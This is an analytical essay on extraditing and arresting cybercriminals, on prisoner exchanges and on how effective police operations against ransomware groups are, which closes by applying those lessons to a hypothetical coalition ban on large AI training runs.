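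Prosecutors then have to ask for the arrest. An Interpol red notice reaches police in nearly 200 countries, including Russia, so it could warn the government protecting the suspect. Prosecutors with a sealed charge can instead ask one country directly, or send an Interpol alert only to countries they choose. A red notice is not an arrest warrant, so each country decides whether its police can arrest someone based on one, and American police can't.

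Switzerland put Klyushin under provisional arrest when he landed, before the United States had sent its full case. Provisional arrest lets police hold a suspect on a short summary of the charges while the other country prepares its formal extradition request. Treaties set a deadline for that request, commonly between 40 and 60 days, and the United States took 29.

States that shelter criminals also use travel arrests, but they can lose a suspect if they don't file a formal request. In June 2026 Armenian police arrested Mikhail Verbitsky, a Russian mathematician, at Yerevan airport because Russia wanted him. They released him within days, although he still could not leave the country. His lawyer said in Meduza's *Russian math professor freed in Armenia* (2026) that he was released because Russia had not filed a formal request.

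Switzerland's Federal Court refused on 20 May to free Klyushin while he fought extradition, as he had requested, Nebehay reported for Reuters. Courts have good reason to worry that suspects will flee. Maksim Silnikov, who wrote the Ransom Cartel ransomware, fled Spain but did not make it home, and an American court has sentenced him to 16 years, according to *Сбежал из Испании, но не доехал до дома* (Antipov, 2026).

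The judge at an extradition hearing decides only whether the suspect is the right person, whether the treaty covers the alleged crime, and whether an exception applies, such as the usual one for political offences, not whether the suspect is guilty. In Switzerland the justice ministry decides first and the suspect can then appeal to two courts. Klyushin's lawyer argued that the Americans really wanted him for his contacts in the Russian government. The lower court did not accept that the case was political, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss court backs extradition of Russian businessman to US*.

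Russia had also requested Klyushin's extradition. Its request arrived on 7 April, twelve days before the American one, according to The Moscow Times' *Swiss Snub Russia Request to Extradite Alleged Inside Trader* (2021). The ministry rejected it because the offence in the request was not a crime in Switzerland, as The Business Standard's *Swiss court allows US extradition of Russian businessman* explains. This requirement that the offence be a crime in both countries, called dual criminality, can also block American requests. The ministry approved the American request for Klyushin on 24 June.

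Klyushin's lawyer told RFE/RL (2021) that he filed a last appeal on 6 December, but Switzerland extradited Klyushin on 18 December, almost nine months after his arrest. A Boston jury convicted him in February 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to nine years. His four co-defendants were still at large when he reached the United States, according to OCCRP's *Switzerland Extradites Russian to US over Insider Trading Scheme Charges*.

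The same procedure applies to a suspect who lives outside the haven. Rostislav Panev, a LockBit developer with Russian and Israeli nationality, lived in Israel. Russia would have refused to extradite him. Police arrested him in Haifa on 18 August 2024, and Israel's justice minister signed the extradition order, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli-Russian hacker extradited to US over global ransomware attacks*. Israel surrendered him in March 2025, when the U.S. Department of Justice's *Dual Russian And Israeli National Extradited To The United States* announced his first court appearance.

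### The arrests of 2026

The table lists the three Russians The Moscow Times counted for the summer of 2026, along with Roman Khlynovskiy, a citizen of Kazakhstan whom Italy extradited in November.

| Suspect | Alleged crime | Extradited from | First American court appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denis Obrezko | Supplying servers to Void Blizzard, a spying group aligned with Russia | Thailand | 9 June |
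| Searzhudin Aktulaev | Sending malicious files to about 80,000 freelance workers | Cyprus | 31 August |
| Sergei Filimonov | Stealing bank customers' logins through fake websites | Georgia | 4 September |
| Roman Khlynovskiy | Extorting hospitals and schools | Italy | 16 November |

These are serious cases, but none of the four men is accused of leading a major ransomware group. According to The Record's *Hacker linked to Void Blizzard faces charges*, prosecutors say Obrezko provided infrastructure, and that cryptocurrency linked to him paid for a server and a domain used in attacks. People in supporting roles may be easier to catch because they don't think of themselves as targets, or there may be more of them.

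Khlynovskiy's case comes closest to a big ransomware case. His group, the 8-Digits Team, was affiliated with the INC and Lynx ransomware, demanded more than $500 million and boasted of holding over 70 million health records, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of “8-Digits Team” Ransomware Group Extradited from Italy* (2026). In the same announcement, FBI Director Kash Patel said the bureau had 157 extraditions over the previous 21 months, up 121 percent. That figure covers fugitives of every kind, so it doesn't show how much more often police are catching hackers.

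Travel arrests might punish suspects, but they can come years too late to interrupt a campaign. *Russian Man Extradited Over Malware Campaign Targeting Freelancers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Aktulaev's alleged campaign ended in November 2017, Cypriot police arrested him in May 2025, and Cyprus took another 15 months to extradite him.

Filimonov's case moved much faster. Prosecutors say his scheme ran until October 2025. A grand jury indicted him on 4 November, and he appeared in court in Atlanta ten months later, as Warminsky (2026) reports in *Russian suspect in bank account takeovers is extradited to US*. Even in this case, the FBI seized a web domain behind the scheme months before he appeared in court, in December 2025.

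The punishment also varies widely. Silnikov got 16 years. Karen Vardanyan, an Armenian member of the Ryuk ransomware group whom Ukraine extradited in 2025, pleaded guilty and got two years in prison and an order to repay $1.2 million, according to Greig (2026), in *Ryuk ransomware operator gets 2-year sentence after extorting victims for $1.2 million*. Prosecutors said he and his accomplices had collected at least $15 million.

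### The detention of Aleksandr Ermakov

Armenian police may have arrested the wrong man in June 2026. On the 28th they detained Aleksandr Ermakov, a Russian tourist, at Yerevan airport. The United States had asked for a man of that name whom it suspects of taking part in attacks by the ransomware group REvil. The tourist's lawyers say it wants a different Aleksandr Ermakov.

Russians also have a patronymic, a middle name formed from their father's first name. The prisoner is Aleksandr Yuryevich Ermakov. His lawyers think the Americans want Aleksandr Gennadievich Ermakov, who is under sanctions over his alleged links to REvil. The lawyers say the charges and the Interpol notice did not include a patronymic, according to SC Media's *Lawyers say Russian tourist detained in Armenia over mistaken identity* (2026).

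Russian police arrested the other Ermakov over a different ransomware program, Sugarlocker, KrebsOnSecurity reported. In 2024 a Russian court gave him two years of restricted liberty, a sentence served outside prison. It had not expired by July 2026, according to Kilyachkova (2026), in *Хакер-тезка задержанного в Армении россиянина уже отбывает наказание в России*. Such sentences usually limit travel, so he was unlikely to be on holiday in Armenia.

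The main evidence against a mix-up is a law enforcement source's statement to Sputnik Armenia that the prisoner's details match the notice exactly, reported in PanARMENIAN.Net's *Минюст Армении рассматривает экстрадицию гражданина России Ермакова в США* (2026). In RIA Novosti's *В Армении задержали россиянина, перепутав его с хакером в розыске Интерпола* (2026), the prisoner's brother agrees that the warrant already contained the prisoner's passport details.

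This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it shows only that the Armenians detained the man described in the notice, and whoever prepared the notice may have described the wrong man. If an official searched travel records for an Aleksandr Ermakov and copied the wrong man's passport number, every detail would match and the arrest would still be a mistake. The defence suspects a similar error, an automated name match that nobody checked.

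The timing doesn't settle the question either. The brother said the American warrant appeared only a day before the arrest, according to Life.ru's *Ордер за день до вылета* (2026). Someone may have hurriedly matched a name on a passenger list, but it is equally possible that prosecutors had been watching the right man and kept the request quiet until he reached an airport.

The family also points out that he has no training in computing, speaks no English and used to work for the Russian prison service. This makes him an unlikely programmer, but ransomware groups also need people to move money. A photograph, a date of birth or records tying him to REvil's accounts would be much better evidence. The United States should be able to tell the two men apart, since the sanctions notices give the other man's full name.

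In late July, Armenia's justice ministry was still considering the extradition request, and the brother had heard that the detention might last another 60 days, according to RIA Novosti's *Россиянину Ермакову могут продлить арест в Армении на 60 дней* (2026). If Ermakov is innocent, he had already been detained for more than three weeks over a check that should have taken a day. Armenia does not have to keep such suspects in jail. In an earlier case, a court let a Russian accused of illegally transferring American military technology live freely in Yerevan while officials considered the American request, according to OCCRP's *Armenia Court Frees Russian Wanted by US*.

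### How Russia tries to get suspects back

Russia's easiest response is to tell people not to travel. In 2013 its foreign ministry advised citizens who suspected that the United States had a case against them to avoid going abroad, especially to countries with American extradition treaties. The advice is sensible, but countries without such treaties can also hand over suspects. The Maldives had no treaty in July 2014, when its police handed the Russian hacker Roman Seleznev to American agents, who flew him to the US territory of Guam.

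Once another country has arrested a suspect, Russia can file a rival extradition request, as it did for Klyushin. The outcome depends partly on the law and partly on who decides. In 2005 Switzerland's highest court sent the former Russian nuclear minister Yevgeny Adamov to Russia instead of the United States, where prosecutors accused him of diverting $9 million in American aid. The court chose Russia because he was a Russian citizen and his alleged crimes took place there, according to JURIST's *Swiss to extradite former Russian nuclear minister home rather than to US* (2005). Klyushin was also a Russian citizen, but Russia had not accused him of anything the Swiss considered a crime.

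Countries closer to Moscow may be more receptive to Russian extradition requests. Kazakhstan arrested Nikita Kislitsin, a Russian cybersecurity executive, in June 2023 at the request of the United States, which accused him of buying stolen personal data. Russia then opened its own case and requested his extradition. In December, Russian prosecutors announced that Kazakhstan would send him to Moscow, RFE/RL reported. The arrest that the United States had requested led to his return to Russia.

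A rival extradition request needs a domestic charge, but that charge may not lead to a long sentence. Russia arrested 14 suspected members of REvil shortly before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and four of them later received long prison terms. A court sentenced four others to five years but released them because of the time they had already spent in custody, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*. A suspect facing decades in an American prison might reasonably prefer to be convicted at home.

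Even if the United States gets its suspect, Russia can trade prisoners for him. On 1 August 2024 Russia and Belarus released 16 prisoners, including the American journalist Evan Gershkovich, in exchange for eight held by the United States and its allies, including Seleznev and Klyushin. In February 2025 the United States returned Alexander Vinnik, who had helped run BTC-e, a cryptocurrency exchange popular with criminals, and Russia released Marc Fogel, an American teacher it had jailed for bringing in marijuana.

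| Prisoner | Arrested | Released | Time in custody | American sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Seleznev | July 2014, Maldives | August 2024 | 10 years | 27 years |
| Vladislav Klyushin | March 2021, Switzerland | August 2024 | 3 years 4 months | 9 years |
| Alexander Vinnik | July 2017, Greece | February 2025 | 7 years 6 months | None yet, after a guilty plea |

An exchange shortens the punishment but does not cancel it. Even Klyushin, the luckiest, spent more than three years in custody. A hacker can't count on an exchange either, because Russia chooses whom to ask for. Seleznev's father was a member of parliament and Klyushin worked for the state. The Kremlin has much less reason to ask for an ordinary affiliate, unless it wants to keep him from talking.

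The greater drawback is that exchanges make foreign prisoners valuable. Russia can arrest a visitor on a minor or invented charge and hold him until it needs something to trade. It can also use this tactic against third countries that detain suspects for the United States. French police detained Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player, at a Paris airport in June 2025 because the United States suspected him of belonging to a ransomware network. He denied it. France released him in January 2026, according to Reuters' *France releases Russian man wanted in US for cyberhacking, lawyer says* (2026), and Russia freed Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher, in exchange, so the United States lost its suspect.

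### The arrest of Meng Wanzhou

China's response to an arrest in Canada shows how much a state will do to protect an executive it values. On 1 December 2018 Canadian police detained Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and the daughter of its founder, while she was changing planes in Vancouver. A New York court had secretly issued a warrant for her that August. American prosecutors accused her of misleading HSBC about Huawei's control of a company that did business in Iran, which put the bank at risk of breaking American sanctions.

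Nine days later China detained two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the businessman Michael Spavor, and later charged them with spying. In January 2019 a Chinese court retried another Canadian, Robert Schellenberg, for drug smuggling and replaced his 15-year sentence with a death sentence. China also blocked much of Canada's canola trade. Chinese officials denied that the detentions were retaliation, but few people outside China believed them.

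Meng got bail after ten days and lived in her own house in Vancouver with an ankle monitor. Her lawyers argued that the American case failed the dual criminality test because it was really about sanctions on Iran, which Canada had lifted. In May 2020 the judge disagreed, because lying to a bank is fraud in Canada whatever the lie is about. The case continued, with hearings until August 2021, but the judge never ruled on extradition.

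The case ended in a deal on 24 September 2021. Meng accepted a statement of facts about what she had told the bank but did not plead guilty, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if she kept to the terms. She flew to China that day after almost three years in Canada, most of it in comfort. The two Canadians, Kovrig and Spavor, also flew home, after 1,019 days in Chinese custody.

The United States asked for this arrest, but China's retaliation fell mostly on Canada and its citizens. Any country that receives a similar request now has to consider how the suspect's government might retaliate against that country's people and exports. It may be willing to arrest a hacker with no powerful supporters but find a reason to let an executive like Meng pass through. China's retaliation could easily discourage other countries from arresting someone like her, even though it did not force Canada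 to release her early.

The arrest did not stop Huawei from operating either, and its finance chief went back to work for the company after she left Vancouver. A large company can replace or work around one executive more easily than a small gang can replace its only good programmer.

### The chance of an arrest over time

Let *p* be the chance that a suspect enters a cooperating country in a given year and police there hold him. His chance of staying free that year is 1 − *p*. If *p* is the same every year, his chance of staying free for *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so his chance of arrest within *n* years is

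1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The yearly chances in this table are invented.

| Yearly chance of arrest | Within six months | Within two years | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 3% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 5% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 11% | 36% | 67% | 89% |

A 10 percent yearly risk of arrest is a serious threat to someone planning a long criminal career, because he will probably be in custody within ten years. But if police need to stop a project within six months, a travel arrest has only about a 5 percent chance of removing a particular person by then. Extradition takes months more, although detention alone may interrupt his work.

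An arrest is more likely if the target can be any member of a group. If ten members each face a 10 percent yearly risk of arrest and travel independently, the chance of at least one arrest within six months is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. However, the person police catch may not be important, and the other nine will probably cancel their trips.

The formula holds only if suspects keep the same habits, and some clearly don't. Mikhail Matveev, for example, burned his passport. Suppose a suspect's yearly risk of arrest is 10 percent while his charge is secret but falls to 2 percent once prosecutors publish it. His ten-year risk is 18 percent if they publish immediately, 31 percent if they wait two years, and 65 percent if they never publish. Under these assumptions, publishing immediately rather than never cuts the chance of an arrest by almost three-quarters.

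People also differ in how much they travel. If half of a group never goes abroad and the other half faces a 20 percent yearly risk of arrest, the average risk in the first year is still 10 percent. But after ten years police will have caught only about 45 percent of the group, compared with 65 percent if everyone had faced a 10 percent risk each year. The total is lower because police will have caught most of the travellers and can't catch the people who never go abroad this way.

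Hinck and Maurer counted five or six arrests among 93 state-linked suspects. If these suspects had been under public charges for two and a half years on average, a rough estimate of their arrest risk is a little over 2 percent a year, or about one in five over a decade. A 10 percent yearly risk would have produced about 21 arrests. The risk is probably higher for ordinary criminals.

This low rate doesn't prove that the charges changed anyone's habits, since many of the suspects may never have travelled much. To find out, researchers would need to compare each suspect's trips before and after prosecutors named them. The known arrests show only that some suspects still travel despite years of warnings and publicity. Obrezko went to Phuket, and the suspected Qilin developer took his girlfriend to Osaka.

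Klyushin's own case allows a small comparison of secret and public charges. The charges against him were secret, and he was arrested on a ski trip abroad. The United States had publicly charged one of his co-defendants, a former Russian military intelligence officer, in 2018, and that man was still free when Klyushin reached the United States.

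## How much these operations reduce ransomware

Ransomware groups listed 977 victims on their leak sites in the first quarter of 2024, when police took down LockBit, and 2,122 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Check Point Research. This increase does not by itself show that two years of takedowns, charges and arrests failed, because listings also rise when more victims refuse to pay, which is what police want them to do.

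### What the figures count

Google threat analysts Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ransomware Under Pressure* against relying on leak sites alone, because ransomware groups usually list only victims who refuse to negotiate or break off talks. Suppose that criminals attack 100 companies and list every one that doesn't pay. If 60 pay, the sites list 40 victims. If only 30 pay, they list 70, which is 75 percent more even though the number of attacks is the same.

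Some of the listings are also false, trivial or don't involve ransomware. Babuk 2.0 invented victims and reposted old ones. FunkSec had the busiest leak site around the start of 2025, but many of its attacks seem to have been minor website break-ins. Cl0p had the third busiest site that year and mostly stole data without using ransomware. One Cl0p campaign added about 390 names to the first-quarter total.

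Small businesses are largely missing from the victim lists that ransomware groups publish. Tom Meurs, a researcher who spent four years with Dutch police cyber teams, found that criminals attack more small businesses than large ones but seldom list them, because a large victim does more for a group's reputation. Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student* also reports his estimate that only 40 percent of attacks on medium-sized and large Dutch companies become known.

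Payments are a better guide to what the criminals earn. Companies such as Chainalysis estimate them by finding the groups' cryptocurrency addresses and adding up what arrives. They keep finding more addresses, so each year's total grows for years afterward. Chainalysis first put ransoms for 2024 at $813 million and now puts them at $892 million. Its figure for 2022 rose by 24 percent, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. Payments therefore tend to appear to have fallen when a new year's first estimate is compared with the revised figure for an earlier year.

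American banks and other financial firms also have to report suspicious payments to the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN. Its totals don't depend on anyone recognising a criminal's cryptocurrency address, but they miss payments that nobody reports and include some that victims attempted but never completed.

Group lifespan is the hardest of these measures to interpret. According to Chainalysis, the average ransomware program lasted 265 days in 2020, 153 in 2021 and 70 in 2022. Police pressure may have ended the programs sooner, or the criminals may have changed names more often.

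### The study of 29 interventions

*What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, is the first systematic attempt to find out what happens to a ransomware group after police act against it. The data end on 4 March 2024 and cover 12,250 victims listed by 134 groups. The researchers looked for police actions with 670 Google searches, pairing each group with each of five tools: arrests, sanctions, cryptocurrency freezes, free decryption programs and leak-site takedowns. They checked the results against other lists and interviews with 13 specialists, then merged the 36 actions into 29 interventions.

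In 12 of the 29 cases, the group had already closed or changed its name. In the other 17, the researchers checked whether the group kept listing victims.

| Tool | Interventions | Came too late | Group stopped | Group continued | Group rebranded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Sanctions | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cryptocurrency freeze | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Free decryption program | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
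| Leak-site takedown alone | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Takedown with arrests, decryption or both | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 2 |

On average, sanctions came too late, about two years after a group's first victim and seven months after its leak site had become inactive. Takedowns of leak sites alone came after about six and a half months, when most of the groups were still active.

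Takedowns also seem to have worked better than the specialists expected. Nine of the 13 had said taking down a leak site would be mainly symbolic. Five of the eight active groups that lost their sites stopped, compared with two of the nine that faced only other measures. With so few cases, a gap at least that large in favour of takedowns would appear about 12 percent of the time even if takedowns had no effect.

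### How far the study can be trusted

The figure of seven stops out of 17 interventions may be too high. Egregor accounts for two of the seven, because police arrested some of its affiliates and took down its site six days later. Another is DarkSide, the group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack. Meurs and colleagues say DarkSide may have closed its own site to rebrand, and elsewhere they list it among the groups that did rebrand. If Egregor counts once and DarkSide counts as a rebranding, five of 16 interventions led to a stop and three to a new name.

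The researchers report that the rate of stopping is statistically significant, but they tested it against a rate of zero, which a single stop would disprove. It would be more useful to compare these groups with similar ones that police left alone, because many of those stop too, as the 70-day average lifespan in 2022 suggests. Without that comparison, nobody can say how many of the seven would have stopped anyway.

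Police were also more likely to intervene against groups with many victims, especially many large victims. A group at its peak has more room to decline than to grow, so some of these groups would probably have shrunk without police intervention.

The study's other encouraging result is that groups that kept operating usually had fewer victims after an intervention. Their totals fell in six of nine comparisons, although the average change was not statistically significant. However, the study compared all victims before an intervention with all victims after it, and the two periods often differ greatly in length. LockBit listed 1,574 victims before the 2024 takedown and 19 after it, but the second figure covers only two weeks.

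Dividing the figures by time changes the comparison. The weekly figures below are approximate and assume that LockBit 3.0 started in June 2022, ALPHV in November 2021 and the group Black Basta in April 2022.

| Group and intervention | Victims before | Victims after | Per week before | Per week after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit, arrest of an affiliate, June 2023 | 902 | 691 | 18 | 18 |
| ALPHV, takedown and decryption program, December 2023 | 687 | 64 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
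| Black Basta, decryption program, December 2023 | 382 | 42 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| LockBit, takedown, February 2024 | 1,574 | 19 | 18 | 10 |

Only the LockBit takedown was followed by a clear drop in the weekly rate, and the real drop was larger than the measured one because LockBit inflated the count by listing old victims on its new site. The other three apparent drops nearly disappear.

Because the data ends early, it can also make police look less effective than they were. ALPHV and LockBit both count as groups that continued, but Sadayappan and colleagues include them among the once-prolific groups that later disappeared or became much weaker. Security Magazine's *Countering ransomware* similarly says that some police operations stopped a group at once, while others damaged a group that closed later.

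Meurs's doctoral research presents these results more confidently. Computer Weekly reports that interventions disrupted about half of the groups they targeted, and that the surviving groups attacked fewer and less prominent victims. This appears to be much the same finding as the international study's, with the same weaknesses, because both cover the same five tools. Computer Weekly's headline credits the Dutch police, but the Netherlands took part in six of the international study's 29 interventions and the United States in 20.

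### Following the criminals instead of the groups

A group's leak site can go silent while everyone who worked for it carries on elsewhere. This is a form of displacement, the movement of crime to another group, place or method after an intervention. Displacement also includes rebranding, in which the same criminals reappear under a new group name. Meurs and colleagues found 19 rebrandings, only two of which followed an intervention, and concluded that displacement was limited. However, eight of the 29 interventions they studied targeted groups that had already rebranded. Their method also detects only rebrandings that someone has written about online, and criminals under sanctions have good reason to keep their new names secret.

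Affiliates are even harder to follow, and the study doesn't track them. They move easily between groups. For example, the founder of The Gentlemen, a group that appeared in September 2025, had worked with LockBit, Embargo and Medusa before joining Qilin, which he left in a dispute over about $48,000. The Gentlemen listed 40 victims in the last quarter of 2025 and 166 in the first quarter of 2026, the third most of any group worldwide.

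Check Point Research found that eight ransomware groups, including RansomHub and LockBit, stopped listing victims in the second quarter of 2025 for various reasons. If their affiliates had also given up, the total number of listed victims should have fallen sharply, but it was only 6 percent below the previous year's monthly average. Either the affiliates quickly found new partners or other criminals took their place.

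Criminals can also change their methods. For years, botnets such as Emotet were the main route into victims' networks, according to Symantec's *Ransomware 2025* (2025). By 2025, the most common route in cases handled by Google's investigators was a flaw in the victim's own software, usually a firewall or remote-access system. Police seizures of botnets may have contributed to this change, but nobody has measured how much. Some gangs no longer need ransomware. The ransom negotiation firm Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes criminals who telephone senior law partners and trick them into giving up their data. Gangs that work this way have fewer servers for police to seize.

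Researchers could measure displacement better by tracing affiliates' earnings. Chainalysis (2026), in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, says it can recognise people who work with several ransomware programs by how they launder money. A researcher could use those patterns to follow LockBit's former affiliates and add up what they earned elsewhere, which leak sites don't show. No such count has been published for the LockBit takedown.

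### Four operations compared

Smeets and colleagues offer a more careful way to judge an operation than asking whether the group survived. They assess its severity (how badly it hurt the target), its scope (how much of the criminal business it affected), its longevity and reversibility (how long the damage lasted and how easily criminals could undo it), and its signalling value (what other criminals could infer from it). They also separate effects on one group from effects on ransomware as a whole. The public record suggests roughly the following assessments for their four test cases, REvil, Emotet, Hive and LockBit.

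| Operation | Severity | Scope | Longevity and reversibility | Signalling value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REvil, 2021–22 | High: last victim listed in October 2021 | One large group | The name died, but some members apparently continued under others, such as Ransom Cartel | Mixed: Russia arrested members, then freed several |
| Emotet, 2021 | Very high for a time: police controlled the network | Wide: it supplied several ransomware groups | Offline for ten months, then rebuilt much smaller | Weak: the operators came back |
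| Hive, 2023 | Very high: no activity on its leak site afterwards | One group with 250 affiliates | The name never returned, but Hunters International acquired its software | Strong: police had watched it secretly for months |
| LockBit, 2024 | High: it lost most of its income | One group with about a quarter of all attacks | New servers within days, but a lasting loss of standing | Strong: police exposed its affiliates and broken promises |

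The operation against Emotet affected far more of the criminal business than the one against Hive, because many gangs depended on Emotet, but Emotet came back. Hive's members abandoned it almost at once. The day after the announcement, several people linked to Hive closed their accounts on three crime forums, according to Intel 471's *How Offensive Action is Countering Ransomware*. They had good reason, since the FBI now held the group's messages and records on its affiliates.

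Sorting groups only into "stopped" and "continued" would make Hive a success and LockBit a failure, even though the LockBit operation hurt a much larger business. The framework shows that difference but doesn't set how much each quality should count, so someone still has to decide whether ten months without a supplier like Emotet is worth more than the permanent end of a group like Hive.

### Damaged groups and record totals

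The totals for ransomware as a whole have two parts that point in different directions. Listings have grown enormously since early 2024.

| Quarter | Victims listed | Active groups | Share of the ten largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 977 | 51 | 68% |
| Q3 2025 | 1,592 | 85 | 57% |
| Q4 2025 | 2,416 | – | – |
| Q1 2026 | 2,122 | 71 | 71% |
| Q2 2026 | 2,139 | 93 | Well over half |
| Q3 2026 | 2,830 | – | Below half |

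*The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (Check Point Research) gives the second-quarter figures, and *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports the fall in the largest groups' share. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that Comparitech, another company that tracks the leak sites, also counted a record number of claimed attacks in the third quarter, at 2,627.

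Payments, by contrast, fell in 2024 and then levelled off.

| Year | Incidents reported to FinCEN | Payments reported to FinCEN | Chainalysis, first estimate | Chainalysis, later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,512 | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | – |
| 2024 | 1,476 | $734 million | $813 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | – | – | $820 million | Probably over $900 million |

Ransomware criminals probably earned about the same in 2025 as in 2024, although far more victims were listed in 2025. Chainalysis reports an 8 percent fall, from $892 million to $820 million, but this compares a revised figure for 2024 with a first estimate for 2025. Comparing the first estimates for both years gives a rise of about 1 percent, as does comparing the revised 2024 figure with the $900 million expected as the final figure for 2025.

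Police can ruin a large group without reducing the total number of attacks. Suppose ransomware groups attack 100 companies a month and the largest group is responsible for 25. Police cut that group's attacks by three-quarters. If nobody replaces them, the total falls to 81. If two-thirds of the lost attacks reappear under other names, the total falls only to 94, and 7 percent growth across all groups then brings it back to 100. Listings more than doubled after early 2024, so even the permanent loss of LockBit's entire business would not be visible in the total.

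Check Point describes a recurring pattern in which police disrupt the market, affiliates scatter, and the surviving groups take them in and grow. Qilin and Akira grew this way as LockBit, ALPHV and others declined. But the market's concentration keeps changing. In the first quarter of 2026, the ten largest groups had their highest share since early 2024, and Check Point thought ransomware was consolidating, but two quarters later the ten largest had less than half.

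Smaller groups are also less likely to unlock a victim's files after payment. For example, a bug in the ransomware of a minor group called Obscura permanently destroys any file larger than a gigabyte, even if the victim pays.

### Why criminals earned less

FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) reports that ransomware payments fell in 2024, after the operations against ALPHV and LockBit. Its figures give some support to the idea that police caused part of the fall. Total payments fell by a third, while incidents fell by only 2 percent. The median payment fell by 11 percent, far less than the average payment per incident, so much of the lost income must have come from large ransoms. ALPHV and LockBit had collected more than any other groups in FinCEN's data, about $395 million and $252 million over three years.

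Even allowing for attempted payments, the LockBit figure also makes $500 million, the American prosecutors' later estimate of the group's earnings, more plausible than their first estimate of $120 million.

But victims were also becoming harder to extort for reasons other than police operations. Sadayappan and colleagues cite figures from Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The share of victims who restored their files from backups rose from 11 percent in 2022 to about 28 percent in 2023 and nearly half in 2024. Regulators have also discouraged payment. Outside experts quoted in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* said companies have learned that criminals often keep stolen data after promising to delete it. Police may have helped teach them this by publishing evidence from LockBit's servers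 that the group had done so.

The timing suggests that the fall in ransom payments had several causes. According to Chainalysis figures in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, the share of victims who paid fell from 78.9 percent in 2022 to 72.2 percent in 2023, 63.8 percent in 2024 and 28 percent in 2025. The decline started before the LockBit takedown, and the steepest drop came a year after it.

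That last drop may be overstated, or not real at all. Chainalysis connects it to the 50 percent rise in claimed victims, and if many of those claims were false, the true share of victims who paid was higher. The Sophos survey *State of Ransomware 2026* found that 48 percent of organisations whose data was encrypted paid the ransom, about the same as the average of the previous four years. Meurs told Computer Weekly that about 95 percent of organisations paid because they had no working backup. His figure is so far from the others that it probably describes a particular set of police cases. The three sources evidently count different victims, and only Chainalysis shows a sharp drop.

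Criminals have also moved to smaller targets, with listings shifting towards companies with fewer than 200 employees. These companies usually have weaker defences and less money, so the shift would reduce the average ransom even if victims were just as willing to pay. Yet Chainalysis found the median payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. Perhaps many victims who would once have paid very small ransoms now pay nothing.

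On this evidence, police operations probably contributed to the fall in ransomware income in 2024, because they removed two groups that specialised in large ransoms. They seem to have done little to reduce the number of attacks. Harm can also rise while ransom income stays stable. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), three times all the ransoms Chainalysis had traced worldwide for the year.

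### Whether police should prefer frequent small operations

Meurs and colleagues advise police to carry out small interventions often instead of saving their effort for a large one, and to vary their tools so that criminals can't prepare. This is attractive because a single arrest or decryption program needs far fewer people than the LockBit operation, which took almost two years and involved ten countries.

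Their own results don't support it very well, because they never measured how often police acted against a group or compared frequent action with rare action. The nearest comparison in their data is between single measures and combined ones. Groups stopped after four of the 12 single measures that reached them in time, and after three of the five combined operations. ALPHV and LockBit survived the other two but later declined badly, so every combined operation hit a group that ended or became much weaker, though police chose those targets with special care. REvil faced five separate interventions, more than any other group, yet some of its members seem to have carried on under new names.

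Repetition can also teach criminals to recover. Every booter in the second wave of domain seizures came back, and attacks didn't fall measurably.

The best argument for frequent operations comes from the yearly totals. Ransomware incidents reported to FinCEN fell by 14 percent in 2022, after many police operations in late 2021, and payments fell too. In 2023 incidents rose by 25 percent and payments by 77 percent. This fits Charles Carmakal's impression that criminals became less afraid once operations became rare, though the invasion of Ukraine could also explain the drop in 2022.

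The size of an operation may matter less than whether criminals can replace what they lose, and seizing domains more often doesn't make them harder to replace. Small measures make sense when they need few resources and help victims directly. Dutch police, for example, recovered about 200 decryption keys from one group, though they could give them only to victims who had reported the attack. Investigators can use such measures during the months they spend preparing a larger operation, provided that this doesn't reveal their secret access to a group's servers.

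Police could also test whether frequent operations work. Meurs and colleagues note the legal and ethical problems of running experiments with law enforcement, but they also recommend randomising interventions so that criminals can't predict them. If police could lawfully act against several groups but can't reach them all at once, they could choose the order at random. The groups not yet targeted would then provide the comparison that existing research lacks.

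## Making banned AI training a crime that other states will act on

Suppose a coalition of countries bans training runs above a certain size. A training run is the weeks or months of computation, on many chips, that produces an AI model. One country refuses to join, and a developer there starts a run well above the limit. The coalition's police could try the methods they use against ransomware gangs. But those methods work partly because hacking is a crime in nearly every country a hacker might visit, whereas training a large AI model is legal almost everywhere.

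### Why hacking is a crime and training is not

States punished trespass, theft and extortion long before computers existed, so they had little disagreement about extending these laws to hackers. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, opened for signature in 2001, requires its members to make hacking a crime and to extradite suspects to one another. A member that won't extradite a citizen must refer the case to its own prosecutors if asked. About 80 countries have joined, though Russia has not.

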